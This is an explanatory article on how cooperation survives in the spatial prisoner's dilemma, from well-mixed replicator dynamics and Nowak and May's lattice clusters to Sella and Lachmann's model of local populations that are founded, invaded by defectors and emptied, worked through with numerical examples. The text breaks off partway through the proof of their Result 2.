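# How cooperation persists in the spatial prisoner's dilemma through the turnover of local populations

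## The prisoner's dilemma in a well-mixed population

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a family of mathematical models about the survival of cooperation. It belongs to evolutionary game theory, which treats inherited behaviours as moves in a game, where behaviours with higher payoffs leave more copies. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to help those they meet, while defectors take the help and give none. Individuals interact only with others nearby, so one place can be full of cooperators while the next is full of defectors, or empty. In some of these models, defectors eventually invade every local population, which then dies out. Cooperation still persists because migrating cooperators settle the emptied places fast enough to make up for the losses. Sella and Lachmann (2000) named this pattern dynamic persistence in *On the Dynamic Persistence of Cooperation* and studied the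 conditions under which it occurs.

The persistence of cooperation in the spatial game is puzzling because cooperators in a well-mixed population, where every individual is equally likely to meet every other, lose ground to defectors whatever the initial mix of the two. If the size of the population depends on how well its members do, the defectors can then die out too.

### The game and its payoffs

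In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers each of two robbers freedom if he confesses and his accomplice stays silent. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

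In the evolutionary version nobody deliberates. An individual is born a cooperator or a defector, and its payoff determines how many descendants it leaves. Four numbers describe the game:

| | when it meets a cooperator | when it meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator receives | a | c |
| A defector receives | d | b |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if d > a > b > c. (These are Sella and Lachmann's letters. Many other works write T, R, P and S for d, a, b and c, or use b and c for the benefit and cost of helping, which is a different thing.)

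Defection is the better reply to either move. Against a cooperator, a defector receives d and a cooperator receives a, so defecting gains d − a > 0. Against a defector, a defector receives b and a cooperator receives c, so defecting gains b − c > 0. This creates a dilemma because two cooperators do better than two defectors (a > b). Some definitions also require 2a > c + d, so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot gain by taking turns exploiting each other. Sella and Lachmann do not impose this condition because it has no effect on their dynamics.

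### Why cooperators vanish

Let x be the share of cooperators in a large well-mixed population. A fraction x of anyone's encounters is then with cooperators and a fraction 1 − x with defectors, which gives the two types the average payoffs

f_coop = a·x + c·(1 − x)

f_def = d·x + b·(1 − x).

The defectors' payoff exceeds the cooperators' by (d − a)·x + (b − c)·(1 − x). Neither term is ever negative, and the two are never both zero, so defectors do better at every value of x.

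To turn this advantage into a prediction, one needs a rule for how shares change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) builds one up from a single generation. If f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population, the share of cooperators in the next generation is x·f_coop/f̄: a type that earns less than the average shrinks as a share, in proportion to how far it falls short. When the changes per generation are small, a differential equation approximates the rule. In its simplest form, which differs from the encyclopedia's only in speed, this is

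dx/dt = x·(f_coop − f̄) = x·(1 − x)·(f_coop − f_def).

This is the replicator equation, which goes back to Taylor and Jonker (1978) and Zeeman (1979). The second form follows from the first because f̄ is the weighted average x·f_coop + (1 − x)·f_def. The factor x·(1 − x) is positive in any mixed population, and the last factor is always negative in a prisoner's dilemma, so the share of cooperators keeps falling towards zero.

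Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, use a version of the game in which the decline of cooperation is especially easy to see. A cooperator incurs a fixed cost to give its partner a larger benefit. Everyone meets cooperators equally often and so receives the same benefit on average, but only cooperators incur the cost. Their average payoff is therefore lower than that of defectors by exactly this cost, whether cooperators are common or rare.

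Under the equation, a population of only cooperators stays as it is until a defector appears. The defector earns d while the cooperators earn a, so its descendants spread. A lone cooperator among defectors earns c while they earn b, so its line dies out. Defection is therefore what Maynard Smith and Price (1973) called an evolutionarily stable strategy: once everyone follows it, natural selection removes rare deviants. Although selection favours the individuals with higher payoffs at every step, the population's average payoff falls from a to b as defection takes over.

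### When the population can shrink

The replicator equation tracks only the share of each strategy. If 600 cooperators and 400 defectors become 60 and 40, the cooperators' share x does not change. This matters little where something outside the game, such as a limited number of nesting sites, keeps the population at a constant size, but it is a serious omission where the outcome of the game determines whether the population survives. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues, 2017) makes this criticism of much of the field, including the standard models of finite populations, which usually also fix the number of players in advance.

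The remedy is to read the payoffs as absolute fitness, meaning the expected number of individuals that one individual becomes in a time step (itself, if it survives, plus its offspring). A type grows in number if its fitness is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The formulas for f_coop and f_def stay the same, but the level of the four payoffs now matters as well as their order. Adding 0.1 to all four payoffs leaves the replicator equation above unchanged, because the addition cancels in f_coop − f_def, but in a population of variable size it can make the difference between survival and extinction.

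Sella and Lachmann put the dividing line between a and b:

d > a > 1 > b > c.

Cooperators by themselves have fitness a, which is enough to sustain a population, while defectors by themselves have fitness b, which is not. In one version of the model, nothing limits growth, so a population of only cooperators would grow indefinitely. In another, a crowding factor that never exceeds 1 multiplies the fitness of both types and stops growth at some maximum size. This factor does not reverse the defectors' advantage, because it is the same for both types, and it cannot make a population of defectors sustainable, because it never raises fitness.

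The condition might represent a harsh environment. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, consider a habitat where the basic birth rate is lower than the death rate. Defectors on their own die out there, but the benefits that cooperators give one another can make up the difference. If defectors were the original type, however, they must once have survived alone, which b < 1 rules out. Sella and Lachmann suggest two possible explanations. Cooperators, being more efficient, may have moved into places too poor for the original type, which then followed and exploited them. Or all the populations may draw on common resources, so that the arrival of efficient cooperators made conditions too hard for any population of defectors alone. Zhang and Hui likewise suggest that cooperation may come first in harsh places and exploitation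 second. These scenarios are plausible, but Sella and Lachmann's model assumes the condition from the start, so it provides no evidence for either of their explanations.

With the condition in place, a well-mixed population is predicted to die out instead of ending up as all defectors. The number of defectors per cooperator still rises at every step, so x still goes to zero. As x falls, defectors have fewer cooperators to exploit, and their fitness drops towards b, which is below 1. In some well-mixed models, cooperators and defectors coexist stably when changes in population density alter the game, but letting numbers vary is not enough by itself. Zhang and Hui found that cooperators still cannot invade a population of defectors unless cooperators meet one another more often than expected by chance.

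### One population from invasion to extinction

Sella and Lachmann illustrate their model with a = 1.01, b = 0.95, c = 0.8 and d = 1.2. The numbers are close to 1 because a time step is much shorter than a generation. A population of only cooperators grows by 1% per step, and a population of only defectors shrinks by 5%.

The fitness of cooperators, a·x + c·(1 − x), equals 1 when x = (1 − c)/(a − c) = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. When cooperators make up less than that share of the population, their numbers fall. The fitness of defectors, d·x + b·(1 − x), equals 1 when x = (1 − b)/(d − b) = 0.05/0.25, or 20%. When the share of cooperators is below 20%, the number of defectors falls too. Sella and Lachmann write that cooperators begin to decline once defectors "dominate" the population, but with their example payoffs the decline begins once defectors exceed about 5%.

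Start with 1,000 cooperators and 10 defectors, let everyone meet at random, and multiply each type by its fitness at every step. Leaving out mutation, migration and chance, the run goes as follows:

| Step | Cooperators | Defectors | Share of cooperators | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% | Both types are growing |
| 10 | 1,051 | 59 | 95% | Cooperators reach their peak |
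| 23 | 783 | 412 | 66% | The total reaches its peak, near 1,196 |
| 35 | 193 | 802 | 19% | Defectors reach their peak |
| 61 | below 1 | 299 | under 1% | Cooperators are gone |
| 173 | 0 | below 1 | n/a | The population is extinct |

During the first ten steps of the invasion, defectors multiply almost sixfold and cooperators continue to increase. Cooperators then begin to decline, but the total population grows for another thirteen steps because defectors gain more than cooperators lose. An observer who tracked only the total would see no sign of harm until defectors made up about a third of the population.

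With these payoffs, the number of defectors per cooperator grows by about 19% at each step, whether defectors are rare (d/a = 1.188) or nearly the whole population (b/c = 1.1875). A single cooperator whose descendants increase by 1% a step would need almost 700 steps to produce the thousand cooperators with which the run began, but ten defectors eliminate them in 61. The defectors lose only 5% of their number at each step, so they survive for more than a hundred steps after the last cooperator has died.

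A very small population can survive by chance. McAvoy and colleagues simulated a related game in which cooperators contribute to a common pool and everyone shares the proceeds. They drew each individual's number of offspring at random around an average set by the payoffs, and started with five cooperators and five defectors. In about 85% of runs, the whole population soon died out. In the other 15%, the defectors happened to die out first, and the remaining cooperators were still thriving after a billion generations.

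That escape depends largely on the tiny starting numbers and on how offspring are drawn. Sella and Lachmann's simulations use a less random rule, under which an individual with fitness 1.2 always leaves one individual in the next step and has a 0.2 probability of leaving a second. Chance in reproduction therefore cannot remove a defector while its fitness is above 1, which is the case when cooperators make up more than a fifth of the population. By the time a defector's line is at risk, the cooperators are already shrinking by more than 15% a step.

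### From one population to a lattice

Sella and Lachmann place many such populations on a lattice, a square grid without edges. Each point of the grid, called a site, can hold one well-mixed local population, whose members play only with one another. At every time step, each local population first grows or shrinks according to the two fitness formulas, with some randomness. Each individual then mutates into the other type with a small probability μ. Finally, each individual migrates to one of the four neighbouring sites with a small probability D.

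In the simulation with the payoffs above, μ is 0.0001 and D is 0.0003. At those rates, a site with a thousand cooperators produces a mutant defector about once every ten steps and sends out a migrant about once every three. Neither distance from other defectors nor a chance escape of the kind McAvoy and colleagues observed protects a site for long, because mutation would soon produce new defectors. Defectors can also migrate in from any neighbouring site that is collapsing.

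The lattice does not change the calculation within a site either. A cooperator still earns less than the defectors around it at every value of x, and a population of defectors still cannot replace itself, so in this model every local population dies out after a finite time. Before then, only migrants leave the site, and some of them are cooperators who may land on empty sites. How can cooperation persist if every local population dies out?

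## How clusters protect cooperators on a full lattice

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May gave what is now the best-known account of how space helps cooperators. In their model, every site on a lattice always holds exactly one individual, a cooperator or a defector, so no local population dies out. Cooperators can survive because they live next to one another. Whether clustering could also save the cooperators in Sella and Lachmann's model depends on how much protection a cluster gives, and at what payoffs.

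### Counting neighbours

In each generation of Nowak and May's model, every individual plays once with each of its eight neighbours (the sites a chess king could reach in one move) and once with itself, and adds up its payoffs. Each site then takes the type of the highest scorer among its occupant and the eight neighbours. All sites update simultaneously, and the process is deterministic once the starting arrangement is set.

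Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. In the letters of the previous section, a = 1, d = T and b = c = 0. Since a strict prisoner's dilemma needs b > c, this game lies on the border of one. The simplification leaves T, the temptation to defect, as the only number to vary, and a player's score depends only on how many cooperators it meets:

| Individual | Cooperators met, out of nine | Score |
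|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with no defector next to it | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator on a flat front | 6 | 6 |
| Defector on a flat front | 3 | 3T |
| Defector at the corner of a square block | 5 | 5T |
| Lone defector among cooperators | 8 | 8T |

On the lattice, unlike in a well-mixed population, a cooperator inside a cluster meets only cooperators, while a successful defector surrounds itself with other defectors, from whom it earns nothing. Nowak and Sigmund (1999) point out in *Games on Grids* that only the border between the types matters. For some payoffs, cooperators die out even though they earn more on average than defectors, because the few defectors that touch cooperators earn the most.

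A 3×3 block of defectors in a world of cooperators grows to 5×5 in one step if T > 1.8. Each corner defector scores 5T, and every cooperator bordering the block touches at least one of these corners. Each bordering cooperator also touches a cooperator further out that scores 9, so the corner defector takes the site if 5T > 9. If T is a little below 1.8, the block stays at nine sites.

A defector on a flat front meets three cooperators and scores 3T, while the cooperators facing it score 6, so a cooperator takes over the defector's site if T < 2. When T is between 1.8 and 2, both types can spread. Defectors expand from the corners of the 5×5 block, while cooperators take over sites in the middle of each side. Above 2, the flat fronts stop moving, but defectors still gain at corners.

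Leaving out self-play changes the thresholds but not the reasoning behind them. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, analyses a version in which individuals play only with their eight neighbours. A cooperator far from any defector then scores 8 and one on a flat front scores 5, so the two conditions become 5T > 8 and 5 > 3T. Both types spread only when T is between 1.6 and about 1.67, a range a third as wide as with self-play.

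Cooperators must start in a group, because a lone cooperator among defectors disappears in one generation. In Nowak's version, a 3×3 block of cooperators can expand into a lattice of defectors if T is below 5/3, and persists without growing if T is between 5/3 and 8/3. One particular group of ten cooperators moves across the lattice, and when two such groups collide, they can start an expansion.

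### Shifting patterns and the 32%

When T is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators grow, collide, break up and form again. From most starting arrangements, the share of cooperators settles near 32% and fluctuates around that level. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) rebuilt the model in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and found the same share, about 31.8%, at T = 1.85. Nowak reports a share of about 30% in the corresponding parameter range for the model without self-play.

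Outside the strip, patterns change much less, and the final share of cooperators depends on the starting arrangement. At T = 1.55 in the version without self-play, a fixed network of defectors runs through a lattice of mostly cooperators. At T = 1.70, a few fixed clusters of cooperators sit among defectors.

Nowak and May also started with a single defector in the centre of a 99×99 lattice of cooperators. Because the rules treat all directions alike, the pattern stays symmetrical as it grows, changing each generation like a kaleidoscope. They used a very large pattern of this kind to estimate the long-run share of cooperators as 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. This estimate also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts.

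Neither the patterns nor the share lasts forever on a finite lattice. There are only finitely many arrangements, and fixed rules give each one a single successor, so the sequence must eventually repeat or stop changing. Wu, Fu and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, proved this for a broad class of games and networks, excluding the special payoffs at which the two types can tie. In their simulations at T = 1.951, a 20×20 lattice reached its final cycle within hundreds to thousands of generations, while a 30×30 lattice generally needed millions or tens of millions.

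The 99×99 kaleidoscope entered its final cycle after 1,016,833,950 generations. Only sixteen groups of six cooperators remained, each rotating in place through a cycle of four generations. These 96 cooperators occupied about 1% of the 9,801 sites, compared with the estimated 32%. The 1% is the true long-run share on that lattice. But the time to reach the final cycle rises so steeply with lattice size that a large lattice would stay near 32% for longer than any biological process could run. The 32% is therefore best read as the level during a very long transitional phase.

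### The dispute over simultaneous updating

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that few natural populations have a clock that makes all their members change at once. They repeated the 99×99 simulation, except that at most one site changed at a time and scores were always up to date. Every individual was a defector within about a hundred generations, where a generation is the time in which each site changes once on average. They report the same outcome whenever the starting arrangement included at least one defector.

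The neighbour counts help to explain the collapse. If one defector on a long flat front turns into a cooperator before the others, the defectors on either side of it now meet four cooperators and score 4T, which is more than 7.2 when T is above 1.8. The best-placed cooperators nearby score only 7, so the new cooperator's site reverts when its turn comes again. The front can therefore advance as a whole row but not one site at a time. Changes at different times also make borders ragged, and a defector in a ragged border may touch five or more cooperators. It then scores more than 9, which no cooperator can match. Nowak says more generally that randomness disturbs straight borders and that irregular ones favour defectors.

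Huberman and Glance also tested delayed information, with sites changing one at a time but based on old scores. Cooperation returned, and it increased with the length of the delay. Their criticism therefore concerns the timing of both action and information, and some natural populations might have the delays that cooperators need.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations over a much wider range of conditions. They varied T from 1 to 2 and replaced the rule that the best scorer always takes the site with a lottery. If A is an individual's score, the probability that a cooperator takes the site is

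(sum of Aᵐ over the cooperators in the neighbourhood) / (sum of Aᵐ over everyone in it).

At m = 0 scores have no influence. At m = 1 the chance of success is proportional to the score, and as m grows without limit the rule approaches the original one. According to Nowak and Sigmund's summary, Huberman and Glance were right that coexistence needs simultaneous updating under the original rule when T is high. But in substantial parts of the range, cooperators persisted whether sites changed simultaneously or one at a time. At m = 1 they survived for more values of T when sites changed one at a time, although the favourable region was small in both cases.

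Later simulations confirm how delicate the famous case is. In *Robustness and fragility* (2024), Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm start from T = 1.85 on an 81×81 lattice and change one assumption at a time:

| Change to the model at T = 1.85 | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| 4% of choices are random | about 15% |
| 5% of choices are random | about 3%, nearly all from the random choices themselves |
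| No self-play | none, apart from small surviving clusters if nearly everyone cooperates at first |
| Sites change one at a time | none |
| Two defectors get 0.1 each instead of 0 | none, with the same exception |

The 15% applies to the regime in which cooperators and defectors coexist; runs that begin with few cooperators tend to enter a state of almost complete defection first. The last row matters most here because a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection turns the borderline game into a true prisoner's dilemma. At T = 1.3, however, cooperators made up more than half of the population with all four changes combined, including the higher noise level of 5%. The survival of cooperators in clusters is thus more robust than the perpetual motion at T between 1.8 and 2 that made the model famous.

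Timing also matters less than how individuals choose whom to copy. Grilo and Correia, in *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, compared rules on grids and on networks with some or all links rewired at random. Under the lottery rule, updating sites at different times reduced cooperation only when there was very little noise, and usually increased it otherwise. Under a rule that forbade copying anyone with a lower score, timing made almost no difference. The dispute over timing began with a combination of rule and payoff that is especially sensitive to it.

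### How small the favourable range is

Nowak and May varied only T, but Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, also varied c, the payoff of an exploited cooperator, while keeping a = 1 and b = 0. This covers the true prisoner's dilemma, where c is negative, along with other games between two types. He compared 51×51 lattices with well-mixed populations, using two starting shares of cooperators (20% and 80%), two kinds of timing and three copying rules.

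In most of the region where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, space made no difference and defectors took over. The exception was a small area with a modest temptation and a modest loss from being exploited. A front count again gives its approximate limit. Without self-play, a cooperator in the middle of the side of a 3×3 cluster meets five cooperators and three defectors and scores 5 + 3c. The defector opposite scores 3T. The cluster can grow along its sides if

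5 + 3c > 3T, or T < c + 5/3.

Since T must exceed 1, this condition cannot hold when c is below −2/3. For individuals with four neighbours, the corners of a cooperative cluster set the corresponding limit, T < 2 + 2c.

Many studies of the prisoner's dilemma use payoffs that lie outside the area. These payoffs are 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. They rescale to T = 2 and c = −0.5, but the condition requires T to be below about 1.17. Hauert notes that these payoffs lead to defection everywhere, as does the milder variant with 4 in place of 5.

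Hauert found that it made little difference whether sites were updated simultaneously or separately, but that noise in copying had a large effect. When individuals copied neighbours in proportion to their scores, cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma. When the best scorer took the site, static islands of cooperators survived in some cases beyond the limit if cooperators were common at the start, but the slightest random disturbance destroyed these islands.

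Hauert's survey sampled payoffs in steps of 0.2, which is wider than the entire range of payoffs that produces perpetual motion in Nowak's version, so it provides little evidence about the case that Huberman and Glance criticized. Each run also lasted only 48 generations, and Hauert averaged over the last 24. Hauert acknowledges that short runs tend to overstate the share of the rarer type. In the prisoner's dilemma that is usually the cooperators, so the range in which they survive indefinitely may be even smaller than Hauert found.

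### Where the protection ends

The payoffs that Sella and Lachmann use to illustrate their model (a = 1.01, b = 0.95, c = 0.8 and d = 1.2) are far outside Hauert's favourable area. Suppose individuals with these payoffs filled a lattice, played with eight neighbours and followed the rule that the best scorer takes the site. A defector on a straight border with cooperators would score 3 × 1.2 + 5 × 0.95 = 8.35, while a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate would score 8 × 1.01 = 8.08. Since even the safest cooperators would score less than defectors at the border, a cluster of any size would lose a row of sites on every side in each generation. This calculation does not simulate Sella and Lachmann's model, in which each site holds a whole population, but it shows that ordinary clustering would not save cooperators at these payoffs.

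Clusters also depend on individuals staying put. Nowak and May's model has no mutation or migration, so a defector can enter a cluster only from its edge. A defector placed in the middle would score 8T and, if T is above 9/8, would take all eight neighbouring sites in the next generation. If T is above 1.8, the defectors would keep spreading. The closest test of this is in the simulations of Izquierdo and colleagues, where random choices turn some cooperators deep inside clusters into defectors. Migration could also put defectors there. A cluster might survive occasional intruders at a low T, as the results at T = 1.3 suggest, but the argument that clusters protect cooperators is weakest where individuals move freely.

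On a full lattice, the damage that defectors do to a population also never empties a site. A defector among other defectors scores 0 in Nowak and May's model but keeps its site until a neighbour with a higher score takes it. Since there are no empty sites to settle, cooperators can gain ground only by outscoring defectors at a border. Nowak and Sigmund report that cooperation persists easily, even at very high T, if sites near low scorers can become empty, because cooperators can then move into them.

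## The life cycle of a local population, from founding to extinction

In Sella and Lachmann's model, defectors empty the sites they take over, which gives migrating cooperators somewhere to settle. Ecologists had already used this idea to explain how predators and prey can survive together. Each local population of cooperators passes through much the same stages as a patch of prey. By adding up the individuals present at each stage, one can work out how many cooperators and defectors a site sends to its neighbours before its population dies out.

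### Maynard Smith's patches of predators and prey

In a small closed space, an efficient predator tends to eat all its prey and then starve. Jones (1975), in *Stability Implications of Dispersal Linked Ecological Models*, notes that in the 1930s Georgy Gause could keep a microscopic predator and its prey alive together only by adding new prey now and then.

In 1974, the biologist John Maynard Smith described how a predator and its prey could both survive across many patches of habitat while dying out in each one. Prey from elsewhere settle an empty patch. Predators later find it, eat all the prey and die, which leaves the patch empty again. Maynard Smith simulated 25 such patches. According to Jones, he concluded that lasting coexistence was more likely when the prey were highly mobile and had some refuge, the predators migrated for a limited period, and there were many patches. Sella and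 Lachmann quote his view that such models "can rather easily give persistent coexistence", without a careful choice of parameters.

For the system to persist, the patches must not all empty at once. Sabelis and Diekmann (1988) compare the process to a game of hide and seek, because predators cannot wipe out their prey everywhere at once while local cycles are out of step. The model in *Predator-prey fluctuations in patchy environments* (Gurney and Nisbet, 1978) records only which species are present in each patch, not how many individuals. The chance that prey colonize an empty patch is proportional to the share of patches that hold prey, and predators can settle only where there are prey. The system persists because recolonization is as frequent as local extinction.

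Real patches need not follow this sequence exactly. Nachman and Borregaard (2010), in *From complex spatial dynamics to simple Markov chain models*, simulated spider mites and predatory mites on 400 greenhouse cucumber plants. A plant with only spider mites went 13.4 days on average before predators arrived. But predators sometimes left before they had eaten all the prey, and new prey sometimes arrived on plants where only predators remained. When the simulated predators were less efficient at finding food, they never cleared a plant of prey, and no plant became empty.

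In Sella and Lachmann's model, cooperators correspond to prey and defectors to predators. The payoffs always make defectors "efficient" predators, since they outgrow cooperators in every mixture and cannot sustain themselves alone. However, isolation protects cooperators less than it protects prey, because cooperators can mutate into defectors.

### The growth rule

Each time step consists of growth, mutation and migration. Crowding multiplies growth at a site by a factor g(n), where n is the total number of individuals there. If the site has n_c cooperators and n_d defectors, each cooperator leaves g(n)·(a·n_c + c·n_d)/n individuals on average, and each defector leaves g(n)·(d·n_c + b·n_d)/n. Without crowding, g(n) = 1.

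The lattice is infinite in the mathematical definition. The simulations that Sella and Lachmann show use 32 × 32 sites with opposite edges joined.

The averages count each individual as meeting itself, so a lone cooperator has fitness a, as if it had a cooperative partner. Sella and Lachmann note that leaving out this meeting would require a separate definition of a lone individual's fitness, but would not change their results qualitatively. The assumption still matters because every new population starts from one migrant. If cooperation helped only those with a partner and a lone cooperator had a fitness below 1, most founders would die while still alone.

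### One cycle in numbers

This example uses the earlier payoffs (a = 1.01, b = 0.95, c = 0.8 and d = 1.2), with μ = 0.0001, D = 0.0003 and no crowding. Under the simulation's reproduction rule, a cooperator that arrives at an empty site always leaves one individual at each step, and leaves a second with probability 0.01. Its line therefore cannot die out by chance while no defector is present, although it takes 100 steps on average to grow from one individual to two. A defector that arrives at an empty site has a fitness of 0.95 and disappears after about 20 steps, so only cooperators can found lasting populations.

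The size a population reaches before its first defector appears depends on μ. Each cooperator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating at each step, so the first mutant appears after an average of 10,000 cooperator-steps (a cooperator-step is one cooperator present for one step). A population that grows by 1% per step from a single founder accumulates 9,900 cooperator-steps by the time it has 100 members. If no defector arrives from outside, the first one will therefore appear when there are about 100 cooperators.

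One defector among 100 cooperators is the same mixture as ten among 1,000, the starting point of the run described earlier. Without crowding, the invasion follows the same course at a tenth of the size. Leaving out chance, the whole cycle looks like this:

| Step | Cooperators | Defectors | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A cooperator founds the population |
| 463 | 100 | 1 | The first defector appears |
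| 473 | 105 | 6 | Cooperators reach their peak |
| 498 | 19 | 80 | Defectors reach their peak |
| 513 | below 1 | 52 | Cooperators are gone |
| 591 | 0 | below 1 | The site is empty |

For more than three quarters of the cycle, the site contains only cooperators. After they disappear, defectors remain for another 78 steps. A new cooperator that arrives during this time is unlikely to restart the cycle, because even if only one defector is present, the cooperator's fitness is (1.01 + 0.8)/2, or about 0.9.

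How reliably founders succeed depends on the rule for reproduction. Suppose instead that at each step an individual has a 4% chance of dying and a 5% chance of becoming two. Its average fitness is still 1.01, but a lone founder's line now dies out with probability 0.04/0.05, or 80%, even if no defector arrives. Sella and Lachmann point out that their formulas depend only on average growth, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors would indeed change little under this rule, but a typical founder would send out far fewer migrants.

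### How many migrants leave, and of which type

A site affects its neighbours only through the individuals that leave it. Since every individual has the same probability D of leaving at each step, the number of migrants depends on how many individuals are present and for how long. Sella and Lachmann therefore define S_c as the number of cooperators at the site, added up over all the steps of a life cycle, and S_d as the same sum for defectors. On average, D·S_c cooperators and D·S_d defectors leave during the cycle. Two quantities describe this outflow:

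M = D·(S_c + S_d), the total number of migrants

R = S_c/S_d, the ratio of cooperators to defectors among them.

In the cycle above, S_c is about 12,900 and S_d about 3,100. The site therefore sends out an average of 3.9 cooperators and 0.9 defectors, which makes M about 4.8 and R about 4.1. Most of the cooperators leave before the first defector appears, since 9,900 of the 12,900 cooperator-steps fall in that period. The 3.9 emigrating cooperators can replace the population they came from only if enough of them find an empty site.

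### Why the payoffs fix the ratio

Calculating S_c and S_d separately requires following the whole cycle. When there is no crowding, Sella and Lachmann's Result 1 gives the ratio between the two without doing so.

Write w for n_c·n_d/n, which measures how much contact there is between the two types at a given step. Rearranging the fitness formulas gives the average change in each number over one step:

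change in n_c = (a − 1)·n_c − (a − c)·w

change in n_d = −(1 − b)·n_d + (d − b)·w.

The first term in each equation describes how the type would grow or shrink alone. Cooperators would grow at the rate a − 1, and defectors would shrink at the rate 1 − b. The other term describes the effect of contact between the two types. A cooperator that meets a defector instead of another cooperator loses a − c, and a defector that meets a cooperator instead of another defector gains d − b.

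Now add up each equation over the whole cycle, and let W be the sum of w. Cooperators start with one individual and end with none, so their changes add up to −1. Defectors also end with none, but the first of them comes from mutation or migration, which the equation leaves out. The changes that the equation does cover must therefore remove one more defector than they add, and they too come to −1:

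(a − 1)·S_c − (a − c)·W = −1

−(1 − b)·S_d + (d − b)·W = −1.

The total contact W appears in both lines. To eliminate it, multiply the first line by d − b and the second by a − c, and add them:

(a − 1)(d − b)·S_c − (1 − b)(a − c)·S_d = −(a − c) − (d − b).

In the example, each product on the left is between 32 and 33, while the right-hand side is −0.46. If the right-hand side is treated as zero, the ratio is

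R ≈ [(1 − b)/(a − 1)]·[(a − c)/(d − b)].

With a = 1.01, the formula gives R = (0.05/0.01)·(0.21/0.25) = 4.2. Each unit of contact removes 0.21 cooperators. Since cooperators grow by 0.01 per individual per step, they need 21 cooperator-steps to make up the loss. The same contact adds 0.25 defectors, which offsets the defectors' losses of 0.05 per individual per step for 5 defector-steps. Over the cycle, gains and losses nearly balance for both types, so there must be 21 cooperator-steps for every 5 defector-steps, a ratio of 4.2.

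If a is 1.06 instead, cooperators lose slightly more from each unit of contact (0.26), but each individual makes up the loss six times as fast, so recovery takes only about 4.3 cooperator-steps. R falls to about 0.87, which means that more defectors than cooperators leave the site, even though cooperators do better than before in every mixture. This reversal can determine whether cooperation lasts across the lattice.

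The formula also works for sites that exchange migrants with their neighbours. Sella and Lachmann varied a in lattice simulations, keeping the other payoffs fixed, and measured values of R very close to those the formula gives.

### Why an early or late invasion changes little

Mutation and migration determine when the first defector arrives, but they do not appear in the formula for R because a later invasion makes the whole cycle larger without changing its shape.

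Suppose the first defector arrives 70 steps later than in the example. By then there are about 200 cooperators but still only one defector, so defectors start with half the share they had in the example. They need about four extra steps to reach that earlier starting share, and the cooperators grow by another 4% in that time. From then on, both populations follow the same course as in the example, at about 2.09 times the size. S_c and S_d are both larger by this factor, so their ratio stays the same.

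For a delay of Δ steps, the factor is

K = a^(Δ·[1 + log a/log(d/a)]).

The 1 in the square brackets stands for the cooperators' growth during the delay, and the fraction for their growth while the defectors catch up. (The published formula has log(a/d) instead of log(d/a), which gives the fraction the wrong sign.) In Sella and Lachmann's simulation with a = 1.01, the population at a single site rises and collapses repeatedly. The peaks differ widely in height because the first defector arrives at different times, but the cycles have similar shapes.

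Very early invasions are an exception, because the right-hand side of the combined equation is then no longer negligible. If the first defector arrives when there are only ten cooperators, R is about 3.6 instead of 4.2, but with 100 cooperators it is 4.14. A site next to a collapsing population may therefore send out a slightly worse mix of migrants than the formula predicts. An early invasion does more harm by greatly reducing the total number of migrants the site sends out.

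Result 1 also requires individuals to meet at random within a site. The same quantity w then determines what cooperators lose and what defectors gain, and each unit of contact has the same effect throughout the cycle. W would no longer cancel if cooperators met one another more often than chance predicts, or if the benefit of cooperation levelled off as cooperators became common. Mutation and migration must also be rare, because the derivation counts the arrival of the first defector but ignores all later exchanges. This is reasonable when an individual has a 0.04% chance per step of mutating or migrating, but not when the rate is several per cent, since migration would then drain a site faster than cooperators with a = 1.01 could fill it.

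### When crowding limits growth

Few habitats allow a population to grow until a defector happens to turn up. In the version of the model with density dependence, growth slows as a site fills. Sella and Lachmann's example uses a maximum size n_max and the crowding factor

g(n) = 1 if n is below n_max/d

g(n) = n_max/(d·n) if n is n_max/d or more.

Since no individual's fitness can exceed d before crowding, this factor keeps the average size after each step at or below n_max. A population of only cooperators levels off at (a/d)·n_max. With the usual payoffs and n_max = 1,200, it grows at 1% per step for about 695 steps and then stays at about 1,010 cooperators.

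Once the cooperators reach this ceiling, the timing of the invasion does affect R. Without crowding, a delay gives the defectors a larger population to exploit, so S_c and S_d rise together. At the ceiling, each further step without defectors adds about 1,010 cooperator-steps to S_c, but the defectors still have the same 1,010 or so cooperators to exploit when they arrive. S_d therefore stays almost constant, and R rises as the delay gets longer.

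Result 2 guarantees that, for any target ratio R*, R is at least R* if D + μ is small enough. The proof compares a lower bound on S_c with an upper bound on S_d.

The minimum for S_c depends on how long the cooperators can expect to remain without defectors. A site has at most n_max cooperators that could mutate. Its four neighbours have at most n_max defectors each, and each neighbour sends a quarter of its migrants to the site. The probability that a first defector appears in a given step is therefore at most (D + μ)·n_max, so the average wait is at least 1/[(D + μ)·n_max] steps. If the cooperators need t steps to reach the ceiling, S_c is at least (a/d)·n_max multiplied by the number of steps left in the wait after those t steps.

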